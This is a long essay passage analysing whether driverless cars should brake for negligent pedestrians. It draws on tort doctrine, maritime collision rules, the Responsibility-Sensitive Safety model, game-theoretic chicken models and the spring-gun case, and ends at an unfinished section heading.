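Posner's $1,000 accident, which the injurer can prevent for $50 and the victim for $100, shows how much a duty on victims could save. Suppose injurers neglect their precaution in one encounter out of 100, and victims can see when this has happened. If victims never step in, the average encounter costs $59.50, made up of $49.50 for the injurers' precautions and $10 for accidents. If victims step in whenever injurers neglect their precaution, accidents stop and the victims' precautions add an average of only $1, for a total of $50.50. Injurers might become more careless once they know that victims will step in, but they would have to neglect their precaution in 19 encounters out of 100 before the saving disappeared.

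The result depends on victims being able to see the neglect, because they can then take the precaution only when it is needed. If they couldn't see it, they would have to spend $100 in every encounter to avoid an average loss of $10, and the Hand formula would not require that.

A driverless car is in much the same position. A pedestrian waiting at the curb will probably keep waiting. Once she steps off, her negligence is certain and the car can detect it almost at once. The threatened harm is death or serious injury, and braking is a small burden by comparison. As for the fourth condition, braking may be even less of a burden than the best precaution, which was for her to wait, at least if we ignore how braking affects other pedestrians' later behavior. All four conditions are met unless braking would itself be dangerous, for example because a truck is following too closely on an icy road.

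Faster reactions also extend the duty to accidents that no human driver could have prevented. A car traveling at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet each second. Suppose it needs 43 feet to stop once the brakes are on. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 109 feet to stop, while software that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 56. If a pedestrian steps out 80 feet ahead, the human driver will hit her at roughly 25 miles per hour even if he brakes fully, and he is not at fault if he was driving properly. The software can stop with more than 20 feet to spare, so it has a duty to brake.

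Negligence law can partly account for this difference. Barnes and McCool note that people must recognize the risks a reasonable person would recognize, but that the law may expect more of someone with special abilities or knowledge. A court could treat a car's sensors as such an ability.

If a car's duty grows with what it can perceive, a manufacturer might be tempted to install worse sensors so that the car can be blamed for fewer missed chances. Courts faced an early form of this problem with drivers whose brakes or headlights were defective. James found that most American courts considered only what the driver could have done with the equipment he had at the critical moment. English law also counted chances to avoid the harm that the defendant had lost through his own earlier negligence, so a drunk driver asleep in his cart could not plead that he was unable to steer. The English approach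 is better for driverless cars because it would judge a car by what it could have done with reasonably good sensors and brakes.

The harder problem is how early the duty begins. Suppose that slowing down costs one dollar and a collision costs $100,000. Under the Hand formula, the car must slow for a person who is still on the curb if doing so cuts the chance of hitting her by more than 1 in 100,000. Some people at a busy crossing would pose that much risk just by standing close to the road. A car that slowed for all of them would lose most of the benefit of its green light.

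Barnes and McCool avoid this result in the traffic cases by saying that a driver has to slow or swerve only when the other person's negligence actually appears. Their four conditions don't guarantee that limit, because a very severe harm and a very easy precaution can make up for a low probability. But fast brakes also help, because if the car can stop after someone steps out, slowing down beforehand prevents few additional accidents. Better perception therefore gives the car more to do once a pedestrian is in the road and less reason to slow for people only standing beside it.

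### A life and an incentive

Barnes and McCool also object on ethical grounds that the no-duty rule "sacrifices bodily integrity in order to create incentives." If a car could stop but hits a pedestrian so that other pedestrians will learn to wait, she is injured so that future passengers can save time. The benefit is usually money or convenience, while she may lose her life. Barnes and McCool find it absurd to encourage people to let accidents happen when they could easily prevent them, even if this creates good incentives.

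They draw partly on humanistic economics and partly on feminist legal theory, including work that associates abstract rights with men and care for others with women. The argument does not depend on that association, which many readers will reject. The Restatement already describes the reasonable person as considerate of other people's safety and not looking mainly to his own advantage. Someone who refuses to give up four seconds to save a life does not fit that description, regardless of the signal.

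The argument is less decisive if deterrence saves lives. Pedestrians who expect every vehicle to stop may step in front of one that can't, so a defender of the no-duty rule could say that lives are at stake on both sides. But the pedestrian in front of the car will almost certainly be hurt if it does not brake, while hitting her might save lives only if other people hear about the collision and change their habits. That benefit seems far too uncertain to justify running someone over. Other measures, such as fines, can also discourage people from stepping out without requiring a collision.

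The main objection is that a duty to correct for others rewards people who exploit it. The economist John Cirace agrees with lawyers that people should often allow for the negligence of others, but he also found in *A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* (1992) that under last clear chance the person who acts first has a significant advantage. Barnes and McCool acknowledge that a careless party can bet on someone else noticing the risk and preventing the harm, even when it would have been cheaper not to create the risk.

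Barnes and McCool reply that most negligence is inadvertent. The boy in front of the beer wagon was playing tag and probably never noticed it. A rule designed to defeat schemers would mostly harm people like him. Someone who deliberately forces others to protect her may also count as reckless, which would increase her share of the loss. The legal scholar Mark Grady has argued that the conditions for doing this profitably rarely occur together. Barnes and McCool add that it is demeaning to assume people will readily impose burdens on strangers, since many are considerate.

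This reply is convincing for the human drivers they had in mind. The sedan driver in *Haeg* could not be sure that Haeg would stop, and would have risked his own life by counting on it. A pedestrian facing a car that always brakes takes a much smaller risk. Barnes and McCool's evidence also comes from court cases, which arise only when nobody prevented the accident. An exploiter who judges the car correctly crosses the road unhurt, so court records can't show how common exploiters are.

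## Rules that tell the party with priority when to hold and when to yield

The usual jury instruction in American courts covers both relying on other people and correcting for their mistakes, so judges rarely ask jurors to choose between the two. California's standard wording, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025), lets a person expect others to use reasonable care "unless that person knows, or should know" that they won't. Alexi's *How have courts interpreted an instruction in a medical malpractice case?* quotes a 1968 California opinion about an earlier trial in which the judge left out this exception, although jurors could have found that a prudent person would have foreseen the breach. An appeals court held that the omission was a prejudicial error.

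Other courts say "until" instead of "unless", and a case can depend on when that moment comes. In the Washington Supreme Court's *Poston v. Mathers* (1969), Henry Poston had stopped at a stop sign in Tacoma. He saw Thomas Mathers about two blocks away, approaching a stop sign and a flashing red light from the opposite direction, and began to turn left across his path. As Poston crossed the center line, his wife cried, "He's not going to stop," and Mathers, who may have been drunk, hit them. The jury awarded the Postons' daughter $500 but gave her parents nothing, evidently because it thought Poston had been careless too.

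The court ordered a new trial because the jury had not heard that Poston could assume Mathers would obey the sign until he knew, or should have known, otherwise. Even then, the court said, a driver with priority gets a reasonable time to react. But it left the jury to decide whether it had been apparent sooner that Mathers would not obey the sign. Poston's daughter, a passenger in the car behind, testified that she had known he would not stop.

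"Apparent" can't mean certain, because certainty would come too late for many drivers to react. At 35 miles per hour, a car covers about 51 feet each second and needs roughly 59 feet to stop under hard braking. An observer could therefore be sure that Mathers would run the sign only once he was within 59 feet of it and still at full speed, a little over a second before he reached it. The duty has to begin with weaker evidence, such as a car's failure to slow where careful drivers normally would.

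It is less clear whether general knowledge that people break a rule is enough. Barnes and McCool describe two cases about falls that suggest it is not. A man who had known the exact position and size of a sidewalk defect for months lost his verdict, while a woman who knew only that a roadway was generally in poor condition kept hers. By analogy, an operator who knows that one pedestrian in a thousand steps out does not know that this one will. But in *Watters v. Querry* (1978), the Utah Supreme Court said that relying on others to follow the rules is not always justified even before a warning appears, because some wrongdoing is foreseeable. This resembles the German exception for common violations and could weaken the right of way in the same way.

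### Rule 17 at sea

Ships take a long time to turn or stop, so their officers often have minutes to consider whether another vessel will give way. The international collision regulations of 1972 divide that time into stages. When two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its starboard, or right, side must keep out of the way. Sailors call it the give-way vessel and the other the stand-on vessel. Rule 17, as printed in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), sets out what the stand-on vessel does:

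1. It must keep its course and speed.
2. It may maneuver to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action.
3. It must do whatever will best help to avoid a collision once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can't prevent one alone.

In the second stage, a power-driven stand-on vessel should, if it can, avoid turning to port, or left, for a vessel on its port side. The give-way vessel may be belatedly turning right to pass behind it, and a left turn could take the stand-on vessel into its path. Under Rule 17, the give-way vessel still has to keep out of the way throughout, so its officer can't shift that duty to the other ship by ignoring it.

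Other rules make a breach easier to recognize. The give-way vessel must act early, and any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice, so the lack of a visible change is evidence of a breach. A pedestrian at a red signal gives no such evidence, because she complies by standing still and looks much the same whether or not she is about to step out.

The second stage was new in 1972. Under the previous rules, the stand-on vessel had to hold on until the third stage began. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) told mariners that the revised rules, which were not yet in force, would let them act somewhat earlier. One critic complained in *Some Comments on the Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea 1972* that the change "virtually abolishes the Stand-on Rule." That seems too strong, since the duty to hold still applies while the other vessel is behaving properly.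 But the rule gives no distances, so the officer has to judge when holding on becomes optional and when it becomes wrong.

### When yielding too soon is a fault

A ship that gives way too early can cause the collision its officers are trying to avoid. In the 1880s, the steamer *Britannia* rounded Governors Island in New York Harbor with the *Beaconsfield* on its starboard side. Both pilots understood that the *Britannia* would pass behind the other ship, but a current slowed the *Britannia*'s turn. The *Beaconsfield*'s pilot saw that the *Britannia* wasn't turning as expected, reversed his engines and stopped. His ship lay still for about a minute and a half until the *Britannia* hit it. If the *Beaconsfield* had moved another 150 feet, the ships would not have collided.

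The District Court for the Southern District of New York said in 1888 that stopping in this position is a fault unless it is "reasonably certain" that a collision can't otherwise be avoided. An appeals court disagreed and cleared the *Beaconsfield*. In *The Britannia* (1894), Justice Shiras wrote for a Supreme Court majority that found both ships at fault. He reasoned that the vessel with priority must not thwart the other's maneuver by "bringing a new element into the calculation." Two justices dissented because they thought a master should not be blamed for an error of judgment when someone else had put him in danger.

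In *The Delaware* (1896), a steamship entering New York Harbor failed to keep out of the way of a tug, the *Talisman*. The tug held its course and sounded its whistle, but the steamship struck and sank it, and a fireman drowned. The court did not blame the tug, because a vessel with priority may hold its course while the other can still avoid it, at least without "some distinct indication" that the other will fail to do so. If masters could act on mere suspicion, the officers of the other vessel could no longer count on them to hold their course. The court thought the resulting timidity on both sides "would bring about more collisions than it would prevent."

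In 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that the crossing rules are too important to collision avoidance for judges to set them aside lightly, according to Quadrant Chambers, a barristers' chambers.

The argument applies to driverless cars, but less strongly. A car that slows on a green light may seem to be inviting the pedestrian to cross. If it then speeds up as she steps out, it creates a danger that steady driving would have avoided. Slowing may also surprise the driver behind. But unlike the *Beaconsfield*, which was in the *Britannia*'s way, a car that stops completely before the crossing does not block the pedestrian. The warning against early yielding applies better to two cars meeting in an intersection, because either may stop in the other's planned path.

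Some yielding happens so early that it confuses nobody. The U.S. Naval Institute described a dispute in 1974 over whether the new regulations should expressly allow ships to keep clear at long range, before any risk of collision develops. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the countries that opposed this, partly because nobody had defined "long-range" and permission might conflict with the duty to stand on. They accepted that masters did it anyway, at their own risk. A driverless car can similarly take another street to avoid a crossing where people often step out, although the detour makes its passengers' trip longer.

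### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An officer can judge when a breach is apparent, but a car's software needs a definition. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and they present RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. They point out that a car with traffic on every side can't rule out a crash whatever it does. Their aim is that it should never cause one and should be able to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. RSS has five basic rules:

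1. Don't run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Don't pull in front of other drivers recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case that RSS considers, the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still speeding up, and the car behind then brakes only moderately. The minimum distance d between them is

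d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂).

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed, v₂ is the front car's speed, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time. The rate b₁ is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and b₂ is the hardest braking by the front car that it must allow for. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

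Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second, about 45 miles per hour. Let the response time ρ be 0.5 seconds, and let a, b₁ and b₂ be 2, 5 and 8 meters per second squared. The distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 meters. If the response time were 1.5 seconds, the distance would be about 60 meters. These values are illustrative, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the real ones.

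Each value also sets how far one driver may rely on another. If b₂ is 8, the rear driver may assume that the front car will not brake harder than that. If b₂ were infinite, the rear driver would have to treat the front car as if it were stationary, and the gap in the example would grow to about 54 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that this would prevent normal traffic flow. The no-duty rule has a similar purpose, but here regulators can adjust how far drivers may rely on each other by changing a number.

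When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must, after its response time, brake by at least b₁ until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule won't hit the one in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b₂. They extend the argument to show that no collisions would occur if everyone complied with RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the safety of the following-distance rules. These proofs can't show whether the assumptions about human drivers are right.

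The third and fifth rules apply when someone else breaks the rules. Under RSS, a green light gives a car priority over traffic facing a red one, but the car must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the intersection if it has enough room to stop. More generally, if another driver's misbehavior would otherwise cause a collision, the car must take evasive action where it safely can. This resembles last clear chance, but the car may not save one person by breaking its duties to others. The 2017 definition covers only maneuvers that prevent the collision altogether, whereas negligence law would also expect a car to brake when that could only make the impact less severe.

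RSS is meant to permit some assertiveness. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as separating acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard excessive caution as a defect because it confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

Mobileye has built RSS into its own driving technology, and *Vision Zero* (2019) adapted it to automatic braking in cars with human drivers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, lists a software library for it and a study that calibrated it against records of ordinary driving. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, sets out the minimum assumptions that a safety model for automated vehicles should make about the reasonably foreseeable behavior of other road users, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate. The standard does not specify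 values for these assumptions, so developers and regulators still have to decide how much misconduct a car should expect.

### The pedestrian in three stages

The car approaching the crossing, still traveling at 30 miles per hour, needs about 56 feet to stop. Suppose it is 200 feet, or 4.5 seconds, away and the pedestrian is standing at her red signal. The car should keep its speed. This gives up little safety, because the car can still stop for her if she steps out while it is more than 56 feet away.

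When the car is 120 feet, or 2.7 seconds, away, she moves to the edge of the curb and leans forward. This corresponds to the second stage at sea. The car may sound its horn or slow gently to 20 miles per hour, which would delay its passenger by about a second. At that speed it needs about 28 feet to stop, so if she then steps out 40 feet ahead, it stops 12 feet short of her. If it had stayed at 30, it would hit her at about 18 miles per hour even under full braking.

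Once she is in the road, the third stage has begun and the car must brake, even if the light is green. If the car is 70 feet away and still going 30 miles per hour, it will stop about 14 feet short of her.

The approaches differ most at the middle stage. RSS has no middle stage for this case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that when a pedestrian on the sidewalk faces a red light, the car can assume she will stay there and can keep driving at normal speed. They say the car is not responsible if she enters the road too late for it to stop. The Washington court's standard could require the car to slow as soon as her behavior should have warned a careful driver. Rule 17 would let the car choose whether to slow. An agent's designers have the most room to choose its assertiveness at this stage, because the car can still stop if she steps out soon but may not be able to if she steps out later.

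### Making the breach apparent on purpose

A serious weakness of staged rules is that an exploiter can choose when her breach becomes apparent. If a pedestrian steps out 150 feet ahead of a car, it has plenty of room to stop and must let her cross. Because she breaks the rule openly and early, she faces much less danger than someone who steps out at 60 feet. This is a form of commitment in the game of chicken, because she has made her move and left the car to prevent the collision.

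Better technology makes it easier for a pedestrian to cross against the signal. If a human driver has a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, she has to step out at least 109 feet ahead of the car and hope that he is watching. With the software driving, 56 feet is enough. A pedestrian who trusts the brakes can then largely ignore the red signal, as long as she doesn't step out within 1.3 seconds of a car's arrival.

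Templeton (2019), in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, raises the same objection to RSS. He finds the principle that right of way is given, not taken, reasonable, but expects drivers who learn of it to cut in front of driverless cars because they know it is safe. The legal doctrines have the same gap, since a driver who must react to an apparent breach must do so even when someone created that appearance deliberately.

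A defender of staged rules can reply that they still concede less than a policy of always yielding. The exploiter has to step into the road, where cameras can record her, and can't gain priority just by standing near it. The car's braking doesn't make her crossing lawful, just as a stand-on vessel's maneuver doesn't excuse the give-way vessel. Templeton suggests that passengers could save video of such incidents for the car's operator. The operator would then identify the worst offenders and take complete cases to prosecutors. This would require a lot of face recognition, and it would deter people only if prosecutors acted on the cases.

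A commenter on Templeton's essay adds that a car has options besides yielding and crashing. At four-way stops, Waymo's driverless cars learned to edge forward to signal that they were about to take their turn. This makes sense at walking pace, when a car can still stop almost instantly, but not at 30 miles per hour with someone already in front of the car.

Feints are a harder problem, because a pedestrian who leans forward to make the car slow down takes no risk. The car could defeat this tactic by ignoring such movements and slowing only when someone enters the road. But slowing early protects people who step out when the car would otherwise be too close to stop. They will mostly be distracted, drunk or very young, because a competent exploiter won't step out then.

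The car may be able to distinguish some of these people by where they are looking. Templeton notes that infrared cameras can detect whether someone's eyes are on the camera. An adult who leans out while watching the car is more likely to be testing it than one who drifts toward the road while reading a phone, so the car could keep its speed for the first and slow for the second. It would sometimes be wrong, since a drunk man can stare at a car and still walk in front of it. This would also not help against an exploiter already in the road 150 feet ahead, because the car has to stop for her and any penalty has to come afterward.

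## The case for sometimes refusing to yield

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018, first published online in October 2016), Adam Millard-Ball modeled the standoff between pedestrians and cars at a crossing as a game of chicken. He asked what would happen to cities if pedestrians could count on every car to stop.

The pedestrian can cross now or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going. Each saves time by going first, but if neither gives way, the pedestrian may die. Few drivers want to hit anyone, but some are drunk or looking at a phone, and even a small chance of meeting one of them makes most pedestrians wait. They wait even at crosswalks where they have the right of way, as Millard-Ball notes in a summary of the paper, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Local custom also matters. According to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous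 Vehicles*, residents of Rome cross calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate, because they know how local drivers behave.

UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* recounts how Millard-Ball treated crossing the street as a game of chicken between pedestrian and driver. When a driverless car replaced the human driver, the pedestrian crossed and won. She knows that the car is never drunk or distracted, so she runs almost no risk as long as it has room to brake. Millard-Ball remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to be a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, but driverless cars can't play that way.

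As a result, he expected driverless cars to be slow in dense city centers. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be like driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children." The cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the others to brake. But he thought this might be good for cities. If walking and cycling became faster than riding in a car, more people would walk and cycle, and planners could give central streets to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers at the edges. He also described less welcome outcomes, in which cities might fence off sidewalks and ticket jaywalkers, or people might go on driving themselves because a human driver can still win at chicken.

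Some of the pedestrian behavior Millard-Ball predicts is not exploitation. At a crosswalk without a signal, the pedestrian usually has priority already, but careless drivers have kept her from using it. A car that reliably stops lets her use it. She exploits the car only when she relies on it to stop so that she can cross against a red signal. If a city wants pedestrians to go first everywhere, it can change its rules so that stepping out is legal. That is easier to defend than keeping rules that bold pedestrians ignore while cautious ones wait.

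### How large the threat would have to be

Suppose that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian and that a collision would cost her 1,000. If the car fails to stop with probability p, stepping out is worth on average

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p.

This is negative once p exceeds 1 in 1,001. A car that fails to stop once in 1,000 encounters therefore deters her completely, and because she stays on the curb, it never hits her. Human drivers pose this kind of threat unintentionally, because they are unreliable.

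If the threat works, the only people who still step out are those it can't influence, such as a six-year-old chasing a ball or a man too drunk to read the signal. Suppose a million encounters at red signals include 1,000 with such people. A car that drives on once in 1,000 times will hit one of them, at a cost of $100,000 if we use the figure from the earlier examples. In return, the car saves its passenger four seconds each time it deters someone. Even if every pedestrian would otherwise have stepped out, this comes to about 1,100 hours, or $22,000 at $20 an hour. If only one in 20 would have done so, it is about $1,100. Counting the cars stuck behind would raise these savings, but $100,000 is also a low estimate for a collision that may kill a child.

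A defender of the threat could object that the ratio of 1,000 to 1 is unrealistic. If a pedestrian would have to wait 30 seconds and values her time at $20 an hour, crossing at once is worth about 17 cents to her, and a $100,000 collision is 600,000 times as bad. The car would need to drive on only once in 600,000 times to deter her. It would then hit an unaware pedestrian once in every 600 million encounters. The average cost would be about $170 per million encounters, much less than the value of the time the threat might save.

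This objection is arithmetically correct, but it assumes that pedestrians can perceive such a small risk. Nobody could tell a car that fails once in 600,000 times from one that never fails, and real brakes and sensors may well fail about that often. If people step out in front of driverless cars despite that risk, such small odds aren't deterring them. The threat would have to be much larger for people to notice it, and it would then kill many more who hadn't.

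Such a threat is also hard to make believable. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model jaywalking as a game in which the pedestrian moves first and the car then either brakes or keeps going. She compares the time the car will take to reach her with the roughly 2.7 seconds she needs to cross. The game is solved backward, starting with the car's move. Once she is in the road, braking delays the car by a few seconds and driving on may kill her, so a sensibly programmed car brakes. She can predict this before she steps off the curb. To deter her, the manufacturer would have to commit the car in advance to driving on, even though that would be wrong once she was in the road.

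### Right of way as a convention

A better argument for standing firm starts from the value of having a priority rule at all. In the game Hawk-Dove, two players want a prize worth 10. If only one insists, that player takes it, and if both yield, they share it. If both insist, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury worth −40. A fight is therefore worth (10 − 40) / 2 = −15 to each player on average.

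| A player's choice | Payoff if the other insists | Payoff if the other yields |
|---|---|---|
| Insist | −15 | 10 |
| Yield | 0 | 5 |

If nothing distinguishes the players, the stable outcome is for each to insist at random a quarter of the time. The expected payoff is then ¼ × (−15) + ¾ × 10 = 3.75 for insisting and ¾ × 5 = 3.75 for yielding, so neither player has a reason to change. They still fight in one encounter out of 16.

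Now suppose one player has priority in each encounter, each player has it half the time, and whoever has it insists while the other yields. They never fight, and each averages 5. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because a player without priority who insisted would get −15 instead of 0, and a player with priority who yielded would get 5 instead of 10.

The biologist John Maynard Smith used this game to explain why animals often settle contests without serious injury. In his best-known example, the owner of a territory stands its ground and the intruder retreats. The economist Robert Sugden applied similar reasoning to human customs. In *Spontaneous Order* (1989), he argues that British drivers keep left mainly because they expect everyone else to. The law also requires it, but drivers break plenty of other traffic laws, and even drunk drivers usually keep left. The economist H. Peyton Young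 defines a convention as the equilibrium that everyone expects when more than one is possible. Crawford (2022) argues that many legal norms are such conventions and that they often grow from the bottom up.

The right-of-way convention is more fragile than the convention of keeping left. A driver who moves to the right when everyone else keeps left gains nothing and may die. At a crossing, though, each side would like to go first, so the convention lasts only while challengers expect resistance. In the Hawk-Dove example, if the player with priority insists with probability q, a challenger's expected payoff is −15q + 10(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is below 0.4. Against a player who always yields, the challenger gets 10 every time, even when the other player has priority, so the rule no longer decides who goes first.

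This shows that always yielding is unfair to the person who yields, but not that it is wasteful. The two players get 10 between them, more than the 7.5 they get when they insist at random. Yielding is wasteful when the people who push in gain less than others lose. If a pedestrian saves 30 seconds by making a bus with 40 passengers stop for four seconds, the passengers lose 160 seconds in total.

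In the Hawk-Dove game, a convention that pedestrians always go first would prevent fights just as well as one that favors cars. The game gives a city a reason to have some priority rule and to want people to follow it, but no reason to choose one rule over another. It also assumes that both sides suffer equally in a fight, but in a collision, a car's passengers suffer far less than a pedestrian.

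### Sequential Chicken

The roboticist Charles Fox and his colleagues have made the most explicit case for a car that sometimes refuses to yield. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same point at right angles, each along a row of squares. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square or two. Going slowly loses time, but both lose much more if they reach the meeting point together. Neither can swerve, stop completely or signal to the other.

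A computer solves the model by working backward. Each position leads to four possible next positions, depending on the two players' choices, so once the computer has calculated what the later positions are worth, it can find the best choices in the earlier ones. Suppose the players are evenly matched and equally far from the meeting point. If exactly one slows down, the tie is broken and the other goes first. If both slow down, they lose time and are still on course to collide. Each player therefore chooses at random. Soni and Fox (2026), who have also tried the model on a real vehicle, report in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* that the chance of yielding on any turn rises toward one-half as the players get closer. At exactly one-half, a tie would survive ten turns in a row about once in 1,000 times, so the risk of a crash can be very small but is never zero.

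Fox concludes from this that a completely safe car would make no progress, because other people would learn to take priority over it every time. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Fox compares the solution to nuclear deterrence, where a threat that is almost never carried out still has to be real.

The conclusion is too strong for a crossing with a traffic light. Fox and colleagues found that optimal behavior includes some chance of a collision when the players can reveal their intentions only through their positions. A traffic light determines who goes first before anyone moves, and most pedestrians obey it. The model fits an unmarked road or a crowded parking lot better. Even there, a car that always yields gets stuck only if someone is always waiting to step in front of it.

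Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, also found that when a collision would hurt one side more, that side yields more often. They suggest that a driver in a hurry may therefore have a selfish reason to buy a heavy SUV, at least until everyone else buys one too, and that taxes could discourage such an arms race. This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model to set a car's assertiveness, because the model gives the most priority to whoever a crash would hurt least.

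### Replacing injury with discomfort

Camara and Fox themselves call it unethical to program a car to cause occasional crashes. They propose replacing the rare crash with a mild penalty that happens more often. For example, a car could make an assertive pedestrian uncomfortable by coming close to her. The anthropologist Edward Hall found that people treat the space from about 0.45 to 1.2 meters around them as personal and usually dislike strangers entering it. Other suggested penalties include horns and jets of water.

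A milder penalty has to be much more frequent to deter the pedestrian. Suppose again that crossing at once is worth 1, and that the approaching car causes her discomfort of size d with probability p. She still gets across, so she nets 1 − pd on average. If the discomfort is twice as bad as waiting, the car has to cause it more than half the time to deter her. If it is less unpleasant than waiting, it won't deter her even if it happens every time.

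At walking pace, a car can do this fairly safely. With the brakes and reaction time assumed earlier, it needs about three and a half feet to stop from 5 miles per hour, so it could creep to about four feet from someone, the edge of their personal space, and still stop in time. At 30 miles per hour, a car can't do this mildly, because it frightens the pedestrian by putting her life at risk.

The same may be partly true at low speed. A developer once proposed that cars should lurch "safely" at pedestrians who got in the way. Paul Hansen, the editor of a trade journal, replied that this might work a few times, until people learned that the threat was empty. Camara and Fox could answer that the discomfort is enough of a penalty without any threat of something worse. This is right if people dislike a large machine coming close even when they know it will stop. But if they mainly fear that it might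 not stop, their discomfort will fade as they come to trust the car.

In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether a car should ever be allowed to "edge through" pedestrians, at the risk of injuring someone who didn't move. They noted that human drivers sometimes do this on busy shopping streets, but that a car might not recognize why a crowd had gathered, for instance around an injured person lying in the road. Of the 125 people and organizations that answered, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 made arguments in favor, usually with limits, according to the Scottish Law Commission. The self-driving company Wayve thought cars would probably need to edge forward in most city centers. The charity Deafblind UK would accept this only if sensors always stopped the car before it touched anyone.

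Deafblind UK's concern applies even if the car never makes contact. Someone who can't see or hear the car won't respond when it edges forward, and someone in a wheelchair may be unable to respond quickly. A calm person who is exploiting the car's caution may hardly mind. The Freight Transport Association suggested that cars should edge only toward people who are moving, because those people are able to walk clear. This would help somewhat, but cars could still edge toward a slow walker who has every right to be in the road.

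Camara and Fox's concept of a "trust zone" suggests a better limit. The zone covers the distances at which a car can still stop but the pedestrian can no longer get out of its way. Inside it, avoiding a collision depends entirely on the car, as it did on the wagon driver who came upon the tethered donkey. A car could reasonably refuse to yield while a pedestrian can still step aside easily, but it should yield once she can't.

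### The spring gun

American courts have considered devices that injure wrongdoers in their owner's absence. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that people had been breaking into for ten years. Boards on the windows and "no trespass" signs had not kept them out. In June 1967, the Brineys tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it toward the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun. A month later Marvin Katko, a gas station attendant, broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and blew away part of his leg.

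Katko pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. He also sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). It relied on the Restatement, under which an owner may not do "indirectly and by a mechanical device" what he could not do in person. The Brineys would have had no right to shoot a jar thief if they had been at home, so they had no right to set a gun to do it. Under the Restatement, a warning sign would not have given them that right. A spring gun might be justified only against someone who was endangering life or committing a violent felony. Iowa has since made it a crime to set a spring gun that can cause serious injury (Iowa Code, *Spring guns and traps*, 2017).

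The court also listed earlier cases showing that such devices endanger people other than thieves. A spring gun in Virginia killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop, and another in Missouri killed a boy at the window of a chili stand. A car programmed to drive on once in 1,000 times would also endanger people indiscriminately.

Meyerowitz (2019), in *the Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, considers the case's implications for robots that guard property. The comparison with a car is less direct. The Brineys' gun had no purpose except to shoot someone, while a car is taking its passenger somewhere and the pedestrian has walked into its path. A manufacturer whose brakes sometimes fail has not set a trap, although it may be negligent. But a manufacturer that disables working brakes in some encounters, so that pedestrians will learn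 to wait, is using injury to deter them, as the Brineys used it to deter intruders.

The Restatement's test clearly rules out such programming. A driver who sees a pedestrian and has time to stop may not run her over to teach others a lesson, so a manufacturer should not be able to arrange it in advance. A sticker saying that the car may not stop would not excuse the manufacturer, just as a sign would not have excused the Brineys. The low probability probably wouldn't either, because anyone shot by a spring gun that was loaded on one night in 1,000 would still have been shot deliberately. Camara and Fox acknowledge that a court might treat a death caused this way as premeditated, and therefore as murder.

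Human drivers deter pedestrians because they are sometimes careless, and the law treats that carelessness as a fault even if it helps traffic move. A manufacturer could get the same effect only by deliberately designing its cars to behave as careless drivers do.

The law on edging forward is less clear. Justice Larson dissented in *Katko* partly because the Brineys had testified that they only wanted to scare intruders. He thought a jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to hit anyone, and he would have held them liable only for negligence if they didn't. On his view, a car that edges forward with its brakes ready has a much stronger legal position than one that refuses to brake. The majority also accepted that owners may use reasonable force to protect their property. But the car's passenger doesn't own the public road, and a pedestrian who crosses against a signal has not broken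 into anyone's property. Spraying her with water could well be a battery, an unlawful touching, even if it does her no harm.

### Being firm without refusing to brake

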